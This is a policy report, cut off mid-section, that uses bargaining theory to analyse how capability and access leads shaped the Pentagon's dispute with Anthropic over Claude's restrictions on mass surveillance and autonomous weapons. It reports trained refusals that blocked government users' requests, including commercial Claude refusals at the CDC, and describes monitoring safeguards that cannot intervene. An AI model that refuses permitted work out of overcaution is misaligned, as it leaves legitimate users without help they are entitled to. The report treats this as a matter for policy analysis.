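# How capability gaps between frontier AI labs affect governments' leverage over safety terms

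## What are safety terms, and what gives either side leverage over them?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They rarely sell access without conditions. A customer may have to promise not to use the model for certain purposes, and the lab may add technical measures that block some of those purposes. Both the promises and the technical measures are safety terms, or use restrictions.

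Governments also buy these models, and a government may want no conditions beyond the law. The sharpest dispute so far has been between Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which government documents have called the Department of War since September 2025). The Pentagon wanted a contract clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose and strike a target without a human decision. After Anthropic refused an ultimatum in February 2026, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

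The Pentagon made that designation under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other in September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

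### Where a limit can sit

A lab can limit how its model is used in three ways. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can run separate safeguards that monitor requests in real time and sometimes intervene. Or it can write the limits into a usage policy, which customers accept by contract. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has all three.

Much less of this applies to military systems. The fullest public account is the statement of facts, mostly undisputed by the government, in the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Claude Gov keeps some of the training. Its real-time safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot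 read the scores. The usage policy is looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy has always banned the two uses in dispute, but the court called the ban "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon, the model is static. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, change it, shut it down or see what users type. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it in operations. So if an analyst used Claude Gov to search Americans' phone records, Anthropic would probably find out only if somebody told it. It could then seek the usual remedies for breach of contract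 or withhold the next model.

Training is different because a trained refusal stays with the model wherever it is deployed. The D.C. Circuit relied on this point in its September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and also trains it on a written "constitution" of broader principles. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and said this supported the Pentagon's fear that the model might fail when needed. The district court found such evidence less persuasive. The refusals it discussed, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, came from the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

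The two courts were largely describing different layers, so both descriptions can be right. Claude may have trained refusals on a classified network even if the two disputed bans exist only as written terms. Trained refusals also suit some limits better than others. A request for a nerve agent recipe is easy to recognize, but a request to find patterns in a million call records looks much the same whether the callers are foreign agents or American citizens, and the model may be unable to distinguish them.

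A buyer can also bargain over training. The news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs and received, among other papers, a document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for special models with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The document is therefore decent evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to provide them.

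OpenAI describes a more enforceable arrangement for its own classified work. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) said the company would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software around them and keep security-cleared employees involved. By this account, OpenAI can see and block misuse in a way that Anthropic could not. Outsiders cannot check the extent of this ability because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the copy of the contract it released, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

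### How the Pentagon buys models

The Pentagon signed its main agreements with frontier labs in the summer of 2025, starting with OpenAI in June. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

All four are prototype "other transaction" agreements, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* defines as flexible but legally binding instruments for funding research and prototypes outside some of the regulations on traditional contracts. These agreements may help the Pentagon attract AI firms. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They mostly saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its standard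 procurement rules, and they preferred contracts that both sides negotiate and can revise as the work goes on. Negotiation also lets a lab propose its own conditions. When OpenAI (2025) announced its award, it said that every use had to be consistent with the company's usage policies.

The contract ceilings overstate how much money the Pentagon has committed. According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), it committed $1,999,998 to each of that day's three awards at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. In March 2026, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* still listed total obligations of about $2.0 million for OpenAI's agreement. Losing such an agreement would, by itself, make little financial difference to companies of this size. Anthropic puts the cost of its blacklisting in the billions of dollars, Defense News reported, and most of that must come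 from losing other business.

In return, the labs promised much more than software, according to more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained by The Intercept, many of them heavily redacted. Under the 2025 agreements, all four labs would build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and would give the Pentagon access to their best language models. They would comment on its plans for adopting AI, brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through. They also agreed to forecast the risks of their future models. In exchange, the Pentagon could share test data, briefings on operations and threats, and its own AI plans. Later amendments added deliverables that the government has blacked out. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell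 out while negotiating similar amendments for use on classified networks.

Soldiers and analysts can get models through a direct agreement between a lab and the government, but much of the use goes through integrators, companies that build other firms' technology into systems they sell to the government. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data analysis company, announced that Claude was available to US intelligence and defense agencies on Palantir's software platform. Palantir ran the model on Amazon's cloud, in its own environment accredited for classified work. By the time of the 2025 award, Anthropic could describe Claude as already part of working systems on classified networks. OpenAI's models had a similar route through Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service won approval to offer them at the highest classification level some months before the award, according to Washington Technology's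 *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The Pentagon also embeds models in its own data platforms, including Maven Smart System.

Resale puts another company between the lab and the user. The district court said the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the military usage policy, and it found that Anthropic's part in deployment ended with providing the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. A lab in that position depends on an intermediary to pass on its limits and to notice when someone breaks them, and the intermediary has its own Pentagon contracts to protect.

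### The "any lawful use" memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's objection to such limits general policy. In an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Pentagon officials had already made this demand of Anthropic in the fall of 2025, during talks about offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform.

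Under such a clause, the law sets the only limits on use. According to the district court, Hegseth argued that no supplier should hold a veto over military operations. On surveillance, Anthropic replied that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing statutes "[were] not written to address". On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to do the job safely, whatever the law allows.

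Two other orders in the memorandum affect bargaining power in opposite ways. Hegseth told officials to arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. That gives the government a strong reason to buy from whichever lab is ahead. But he also ordered program managers to insist on modular systems, with components that other companies can replace quickly, which makes it easier to drop even the best supplier.

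### Three roles for the government, two kinds of lead

Like any other customer, the US government can negotiate or leave if it dislikes a seller's terms, and it needs no special justification to do so. The district court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, even while ruling against it.

The government is also a regulator. It decides which companies may handle secrets and which cloud systems are secure enough for military data. It writes the rules that determine what is "lawful", and some of those rules are the Pentagon's own. For example, OpenAI's published contract language refers to a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which the department could in principle rewrite. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing. Without such a provision, a lab that accepts "any lawful use" lets the Pentagon change some of the limits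 on its own use.

Finally, the government has compulsory powers that no private buyer has. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two of them: the supply chain risk designation and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Using state power to change a supplier's terms or punish a refusal is coercion, but it can be hard to distinguish from declining to buy. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, which is close to what a buyer does, while the district court saw retaliation against a critic.

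A lab's leverage comes mainly from how poor the buyer's outside option is, meaning what the buyer would get by dealing with someone else. Two things can make that option poor. One is a capability gap, which exists when the leading lab's model is better at the buyer's tasks than the best alternative, whether measured in performance or in months. The other is an access lead, which a lab has when it is already cleared, installed and integrated in the buyer's systems, regardless of how good its model is.

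Anthropic had some of both at the start of 2026, and reports of the dispute easily confuse the two. Hegseth was describing Claude's quality when he told the company in February that it had "exquisite capabilities". But Anthropic had also spent 18 months being vetted for a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude had been running inside Palantir's classified platform since late 2024. OpenAI says it had earlier chosen not to take classified contracts because its safeguards were not ready.

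A rival can close a capability gap overnight with its next release, but an access lead lasts until the rival has its own clearances and connections. The government can shorten an access lead because it grants the clearances. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that by May 1, 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements to put the technology of eight companies on classified systems. The eight included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which xAI was by then part of), but not Anthropic.

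A lab that wants to keep its restrictions faces two questions. The first is whether being ahead helps it keep them, because the government needs its model, or whether that need tempts the government to coerce the lab. The second is whether restrictions fall across the whole industry when buyers can turn to labs with looser terms, in a race to the bottom where each lab loosens its own terms because rivals have or may.

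## What does bargaining theory predict when one supplier is ahead?

Being ahead helps a lab keep a restriction only if the buyer values the lead more than it values removing the restriction. A small model, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates why. It leaves out coercion, so each side can only agree or walk away.

### When a buyer accepts a restriction

The model uses four quantities:

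- The switching cost, *c*, is the time, money and lost performance a buyer bears in moving to another supplier.
- The effective lead, *g*, is the leader's value to the buyer, minus the best rival's value, plus *c*.
- The cost of the restriction, *s*, is what the buyer loses by accepting it.
- The lab's stake, *r*, is what the lab would lose, in money or principle, by giving the restriction up.

Suppose the leading model is worth 100 to a government that can use it freely, and the leader's restriction reduces that value by 10. The best rival model is worth 85, and switching to it costs 5, so *g* is 100 − 85 + 5 = 20. For simplicity, assume that neither lab has any costs and that the rival offers its model for free, with no restrictions.

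A government that switches to the rival gets 85 − 5 = 80. If it stays and accepts the restriction, it gets 90 minus the price, so it will pay up to 10, which is *g* − *s*. The lab will not sell below its cost of zero, so the two sides can agree on a price only if *g* exceeds *s*. This acceptance rule does not include the lab's stake, *r*, because however much the lab cares about a restriction, its concern does not make the restricted model more useful to the buyer.

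The rule leaves the price open. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposes that two equally skilled bargainers would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured relative to having no deal. When both sides measure their gains in money, they gain equally. Without the restriction, the lab gains the price *p* and the government gains 20 − *p*, so the product is largest when *p* is 10. With the restriction, they have only 10 to share, so the price is 5. Keeping the restriction therefore reduces the lab's revenue by 5 and the government's gain by 5.

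Now let the rival improve while everything else stays the same:

| Rival's value | Effective lead (*g*) | Gain to share, restricted | Gain to share, unrestricted | Price, restricted | Price, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 92 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 97 | 8 | none | 8 | no sale | 4 |

When the rival reaches 97, the government can get 92 by switching, but the restricted model is worth only 90 to it, so it would switch even if the lab's model were free. The lab still has the best model and could sell it for 4 without the restriction. As a rival catches up, then, the lab's price falls gradually, but its ability to sell the model with the restriction disappears all at once, when *g* drops below *s*. The lab therefore has a reason to sign long contracts just after a strong release, while the buyer has a reason to prefer short ones.

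In the middle row, the restricted deal depends on the access lead. If the government clears and connects the rival in advance, the switching cost falls from 5 to 1 and *g* falls from 13 to 9. That makes the restricted deal impossible, even though neither model has changed.

### Who bears the cost

Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational and know each other's preferences fully, but he did not describe how they reach agreement. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models that process as two players taking turns proposing how to divide a pie, with each player losing something when agreement is delayed. If each player loses a fixed amount per round, and the player who proposes first loses less, that player gets the whole pie. If delay instead shrinks the value of a deal by a percentage, the more patient player gets the larger share. For example, suppose a lab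 values a deal one round later at 95% of a deal today, and the government values it at 90%. If the lab proposes first, it gets about 69% of the gain. If the two percentages are reversed, it gets about 34%.

It is hard to say which side would be more patient in practice. Hegseth's order to deliver new models within 30 days of release suggests that the Pentagon is in a hurry. But it can keep using its current model while the two sides argue about the next one, so a month's delay means only a month without the improvements. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives a reason to expect a roughly equal split anyway. Whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less incentive to be tough.

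The result depends more on how the model treats the buyer's outside option. The equal split above measures the government's gains relative to the 80 it could get by leaving. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argued in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) that economists had often used this method naively. In their strategic model of bargaining, an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would do better by taking it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

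Their principle gives a different price for the same numbers. If neither side gets anything while talks are stalled, two equally patient sides would split the 100 evenly. But the government can get 80 by going elsewhere, so the lab has to match that and need not offer more. The lab can charge 20 without the restriction and 10 with it. It now collects the full value of its lead and pays the full cost of its restriction.

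Both methods give the same acceptance rule, but they differ in how the terms change over time. If the rival were worth only 40, leaving would give the government 35, which is less than its half share, so the lab could ignore the rival. The same would be true if the rival improved to 50. A lab that is very far ahead might therefore face no pressure on its price or terms through several rival releases, and then have to concede more with each later one.

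### Could one side simply pay the other?

So far the lab has decided on its restriction first and bargained over the price afterward. The two sides could instead bargain over both together. The government would gain 10 from removing the restriction, and the lab would lose *r*.

Suppose *r* is 6. An unrestricted deal then creates a gain of 20 − 6 = 14, or 7 each, compared with 5 each if the restriction stays. Both sides do better if the government buys out the restriction, for a total price of 13. If *r* is 14, an unrestricted deal leaves only 6 to share, so both prefer to keep the restriction at a price of 5. As long as a restricted sale is possible, the restriction stays when *r* exceeds *s*. The size of the lead affects the price but not whether the restriction stays.

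This applies the Coase theorem. In Medema's (2020) version, rational parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient result no matter who holds the rights at the start. Medema adds two conditions for the result to be the same whoever starts with the rights. Roughly, an extra dollar must be worth the same to a party whatever else it has, and a party's wealth must not limit how strongly it can express what it values.

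The wealth condition matters for safety terms. If a lab starts with the right to refuse a use and has a strong moral objection to it, the lab can turn down any sum. If the government starts with a right to any lawful use, the same lab would have to buy its restriction back and might not be able to afford it. The default wording of a contract can therefore decide whether the restriction survives, even when the parties are free to pay each other.

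Payment may also be impractical. The Pentagon committed roughly $2 million to Anthropic at signing, so even a free model would have been a trivial discount. An official who believed that a restriction might one day lead to deaths would not accept it to save $2 million.

Some concessions lose their value when one side pays for them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that parties often miss mutually beneficial deals because they have no acceptable way to compensate each other. Drivers who meet on a narrow road, for instance, have no custom of bidding for the right of way. A lab that dropped a ban on mass surveillance for a higher fee would probably look worse to its staff and the public than one that the government had persuaded to drop it. If the Pentagon objects to a supplier having any veto over an operation, as Hegseth argued, a lower price would not resolve that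 objection.

Concern about precedent can also make either side refuse a deal it would otherwise accept. Suppose that accepting the leader's restriction would oblige the government to accept the same restriction from three other labs, and that it would lose 10 from each of the four. It would then lose 40 in total by agreeing, more than the lead of 20, so it should refuse a deal that would have been worth signing on its own. The lab may likewise worry that a concession to the government would oblige it to make the same concession to its other customers. Schelling called this defense universal: "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else."

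### Tying one's own hands

A bargainer can also use such worries deliberately. Schelling gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he cannot sensibly do it. If the seller knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the seller has to accept $16,000.

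A lab can do something similar by publicly promising never to allow a certain use. It would lose the trust of employees and customers if it broke the promise, so the promise raises *r*. In the example, a promise that raised *r* from 6 to 14 would take it above the restriction's cost of 10, and the best joint bargain would be to keep the restriction instead of dropping it. But the promise doesn't change *g* or *s*. Once the rival has reached 97, a lab bound by its promise keeps the restriction and loses the customer.

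Officials can bind themselves too. Schelling observed that US negotiators are in a stronger position abroad when a law limits what they can concede and everyone can see that Congress will not change it in time. Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum had a similar effect on the Pentagon's contract officers. It was a weaker commitment than a law because Hegseth could revise it, but a public reversal would have been embarrassing.

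Schelling warned that if both sides commit themselves to incompatible terms, the likely result is stalemate. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* quantifies this risk. When each attempt at commitment succeeds with probability *q* < 1, the model has a single outcome, in which conflict occurs with probability *q*², so a 70% chance of success for each attempt means a 49% chance of conflict. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargaining that can go on indefinitely and in which either side can still concede at a loss. Incompatible demands then lead to delay until one side concedes. A public standoff therefore need not be permanent, but the longer a lab has advertised a restriction, the more it will lose by retreating.

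Schelling also noticed that a party who wants to retreat needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of its original commitment that the other side can accept. Contract language can provide that excuse. For example, a clause that allows any lawful use and then restates the laws against domestic surveillance would let the government describe the contract as unrestricted and the lab say the contract included its limits. Whether such a clause restricts anything depends on the details.

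### What changes once the model is in use

The switching cost is fixed in the model so far, but in practice it changes as a supplier's product becomes part of the buyer's work. This can expose either side to hold-up, in which one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot easily use elsewhere.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can threaten to leave and push the rent down almost to $3,500. But if the publisher has a newspaper to print and cannot find another press quickly, the owner can demand more than $5,500.

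Both dangers exist when a lab supplies a government. Much of Anthropic's investment in Claude Gov and its security clearance would be worth little if its national security customers left, so they have a chance to demand looser terms. Meanwhile, the government's analysts get used to the model and its engineers build other systems around it. If this raised the switching cost in the example from 5 to 15, the lead would grow from 20 to 30, and the government would accept restrictions it would have rejected at the start. A government that foresaw this might reasonably fear that a supplier would tighten its policy later.

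A lab's ability to do this is limited, though. The press owner in the example can stop the press, but Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered. It could withhold the next one, which would hurt more the faster models improve.

Klein and colleagues call behavior "opportunistic" only if it breaks an agreement in a way the other side did not expect. Anthropic had banned the two disputed uses from the beginning, so insisting on those bans does not fit the definition. A government comes closer if it demands that a lab drop a known restriction after the lab has invested. But a government that asks for different terms in a new agreement has not broken the old one, and its lawyers could fairly call that ordinary negotiation.

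Buyers who fear hold-up take precautions, such as keeping standby suppliers that would otherwise not be worth the money or avoiding specialized investments that would lock them in. Hegseth's insistence on modular systems is one such precaution. The theory therefore makes a mixed prediction about how a lab's bargaining position changes over time, because integration strengthens it, but a buyer that has noticed this will spend money to reverse it.

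### Does a lab's bargain wear out?

Political scientists and business scholars have studied a similar problem between multinational companies and the countries that host them. In 1971 Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a company has the upper hand before it invests, because it can go elsewhere or has skills the country lacks. Once the company has put its money into a mine, the country can use the mine as leverage. Local firms gradually learn the business and become possible replacements. The government then asks for higher taxes or more control, and sometimes takes the whole operation.

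Applied to a lab, this predicts that the government will offer generous terms at first and demand more later. A delivered model is like a finished mine in that the government has it in hand and the lab has already spent the money. But a mine keeps producing the same copper for decades, while newer models can overtake an AI model within months.

Later evidence suggests that a host government's power over a foreign company depends partly on whether the company's technology keeps changing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Host governments could gain power where technology was mature and the subsidiaries were not closely tied into global operations. In industries with changing technology and spreading global integration, companies lost power very slowly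 and could even gain it. Eden and colleagues describe a similar pattern among foreign carmakers in Mexico. The government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter the market, but the companies gained power once they had ties with local suppliers and dealers, and the promise of further technology kept the government interested.

A lab resembles these manufacturers more than a mining company as long as it keeps releasing models that the government wants. If its progress stalls, the mining case becomes the better guide. The studies concerned foreign companies and mostly measured success by ownership shares, so they apply only loosely to a US lab negotiating over its usage policy. They are better evidence of how dependence on new technology affects power than of whether a government will tolerate a particular restriction.

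Eden and colleagues also mention a study of foreign companies in India that distinguished the result of a single negotiation from the trend over many. The distinction is useful for thinking about labs, because a lab can lose one round when a rival happens to release a strong model that month and still do well over several years, or win one round and do badly over the same period.

### What a second supplier is worth

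Defense departments have long tried to avoid depending on one company. One way is second sourcing, which *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel) defines as using at least two suppliers for goods or services that are comparable or identical in form or function. In the example with the rival at 92, a restricted deal leaves the government with 88.5. Suppose it could spend 2 on preparing the rival and so cut the switching cost from 5 to 1. If the leader then dropped its restriction, the government would end up with 93.5 after subtracting the 2 it spent. If the leader refused, the government would switch and end up with 89 after the same subtraction, slightly more than under the restricted deal.

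The formal literature on defense purchasing is about prices and production costs, so it applies to usage terms only by analogy. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, model a purchase in two stages. The company that developed a weapon system produces it first, and a second producer then bids against it for the remaining work. The government can also buy a more expensive alternative system. Under the contracts that minimize the government's costs, if the developer reveals that its costs are high, the government abandons the new system and buys the alternative, even though it costs still more. The government accepts this worse deal because the credible threat of switching discourages the developer from overstating its costs when they are lower.

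By the same reasoning, a government may sometimes buy a worse AI model on purpose. In a single purchase, it should accept the leader's restriction whenever *g* exceeds *s*. But a government that expects to negotiate many times might refuse anyway, to show future suppliers that it is willing to leave. The rule is therefore a poor guide to any one dispute, particularly an early one that other labs are watching.

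Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, are more skeptical. In their model of defense procurement, a second source often has limited value, and in many cases it produces lower expected welfare than a single source. One plausible reason is that a developer who expects to share production gains less from developing the product well. But *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* models two rounds of purchasing in which producers learn from experience and new suppliers pay to enter, and finds that splitting an order sometimes lowers the government's total expected cost. The value of a second supplier seems to depend on how much it costs to create one.

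That cost should be lower for AI models than for fighter jets. A second jet manufacturer may need a factory and years of practice with another company's design. Rival labs already train their own models for commercial customers, so the government mainly has to pay for clearances, testing and integration. Weaker incentives are also less of a worry, since the labs would keep improving their models without military orders. If so, a lab's access lead is unlikely to last once the government decides to remove it, and the lab's ability to keep its restrictions will depend increasingly on the capability gap.

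More competition can still hurt the buyer in ways that are harder to measure. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* studied a rule that required US defense agencies to publicize certain contracts. Publicity brought in more bidders and lowered prices, but cost overruns and delays got worse. A government that chose an AI supplier largely for its permissive terms could get a less reliable model and might not find out until it used the model in operations.

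### One buyer among many

Most theory about defense suppliers assumes that they need the government's business. A missile maker, for example, can sell its missiles only to its own government and to foreign buyers that government approves. Bowne points out that AI is different because industry provides most of the funding and makes most of the advances, mainly for civilian uses. A lab can therefore stay in business without military work.

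This makes it easier for a lab to refuse. In the original example, a lab that walks away loses a sale worth 5 or 10, which is small if its other customers bring in 1,000. It can also argue more convincingly that a concession would affect its dealings with everyone else. Those customers can raise or lower *r*, since some may value a supplier that sticks to its principles while others may worry that it could refuse them service.

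Having other customers lets a lab keep its policy and walk away from a government deal, but it doesn't make the government more willing to accept a restriction. It can even make a restricted deal less likely when computing capacity is scarce. Suppose the lab could earn 4 by using the same chips to serve a bank. It will then not sell to the government for less than 4, so a restricted deal requires *g* to exceed *s* + 4. With the rival at 92, *g* is 13 and the new threshold is 14. The government would pay up to 3 for the restricted model, so the lab does better by serving the bank.

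The government also has less influence over a product it did not pay to develop, because it cannot threaten to cut off the money for the next model if that money comes from businesses and investors. But if the supplier has a large commercial business, the government can threaten that business, provided it is willing to use powers beyond those of a buyer. Nash's 1950 model excludes such threats by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) drops that assumption and extends the theory to cover threats.

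## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a D.C. Circuit order that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's restrictions were already in place. In the bargaining model's terms, the Pentagon behaved like a buyer for whom the effective lead, *g*, exceeded the burden of the restriction, *s*. In the fall of 2025, it told Anthropic to remove every restriction for the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors. Claude had presumably not become less useful by then, so either officials now thought the restrictions were more burdensome, or they expected rivals to catch up.

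Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave an account that fits the first explanation. He took over the department's AI work six months into the job and started reading its contracts. In a podcast interview that the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, Michael recalled finding "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using AI for battlefield management and missile defense. He thought at first that nobody could have read the contract. If nobody had, the restrictions had always been burdensome and the Pentagon had only just noticed. Michael was talking to sympathetic hosts, but the original list was probably long, because Anthropic agreed to drop most of it.

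That concession makes sense in the model. In the example with the rival at 97, restrictions that reduced the value to the government by 10 ruled out a deal. If the lab keeps only the restrictions that reduce it by 3, its lead of 8 leaves the two sides 5 to share. Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, saying that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values". That corresponds to a high stake, *r*, in the model.

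Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Many of the emails became public at the end of June through Anthropic's lawsuit, as Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) reported in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*. The account below relies mainly on the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which the judge quoted from the emails.

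### The phone call

In early December, Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Claude could help stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer outraged him. In the podcast interview, Michael described two scenarios. In one, a drone swarm approaches a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI separates decoys from real drones and aims a laser. He said Anthropic's people thought they could work something out for that scenario. In the other, a Chinese missile leaves two minutes to respond, and he said their answer was "call me".

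Anthropic disputes this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of the conversation. Michael acknowledges the company's later denial but says 20 people were in the room.

The sworn statements conflict too. Michael declared that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's red lines. He had earlier described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that neither she nor any other employee ever said the company wanted such a role, according to AIChief.

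Michael and Heck may be describing the same offer. A company that offers to consider exceptions will probably see this as flexibility, but an officer with two minutes to act will take it to mean that he needs a supplier's permission. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

An exception lowers *s* only if the buyer can get it in time, so this one would not have lowered it in Michael's scenario. But the scenario may not have needed an exception, since Michael himself mentioned "a guy with a joystick", and a weapon that a person fires is not obviously autonomous. And because Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model, breaking the contract would probably have led only to a dispute with a supplier afterward. The hypothetical was still effective because it shifted the argument from contract wording to whether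 soldiers could rely on the product.

### The case for each position

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Models like Claude can act in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when they have little supervision. In an email on January 15, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. Six weeks later he wrote publicly that frontier systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Fortune (2026) reported. A buyer has reason to listen to this objection because a model's developer has usually tested it more than anyone else, though the objection should weaken as models improve.

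The surveillance objection, by contrast, grows stronger as models improve. Amodei argued that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of any American's life, and can do so for everyone. Better models make this easier, and an "any lawful use" clause does nothing to prevent it if the government can lawfully acquire each piece. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

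The Pentagon's strongest argument was that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military fights because they answer for it. Hegseth objected to leaving any of those decisions to "unelected tech executives". Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the Pentagon where it can fly the planes it buys. On this view, Congress should fill any gaps in surveillance law, rather than companies filling them by contract.

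The aircraft comparison is a stronger argument against Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance than against its restriction on autonomous weapons. Manufacturers do tell pilots when a plane is unsafe to fly, and Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons was close to that. The surveillance ban was more like a manufacturer telling pilots where they can fly. Anthropic also thought Claude was unsafe for surveillance, but it would probably have kept the ban even for a model that did the work perfectly.

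The Pentagon also wanted certainty. Thayer (2026) argued in an August statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that uncertainty arises whenever a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses". A planner may not know whether an operation would count as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, and may avoid a permitted use to be safe. CDR Salamander, who once planned operations at the NATO-led headquarters in Kabul, compared Anthropic's terms to the conditions that allied governments put on their troops. A district might have 2,500 soldiers, of whom planners could send only 100 on combat missions. One supplier's conditions may be manageable, but planners who depend on several suppliers would have to track all their conditions at once. This is a practical version of the concern about precedent, and it means that *s* could be large even if neither ban had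 ever blocked a mission.

Nothing in the court's account suggests that either had. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force, and Anthropic said that government customers had only praised Claude's performance. So the harm to the Pentagon was probably mostly the risk of later problems, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

### January and early February

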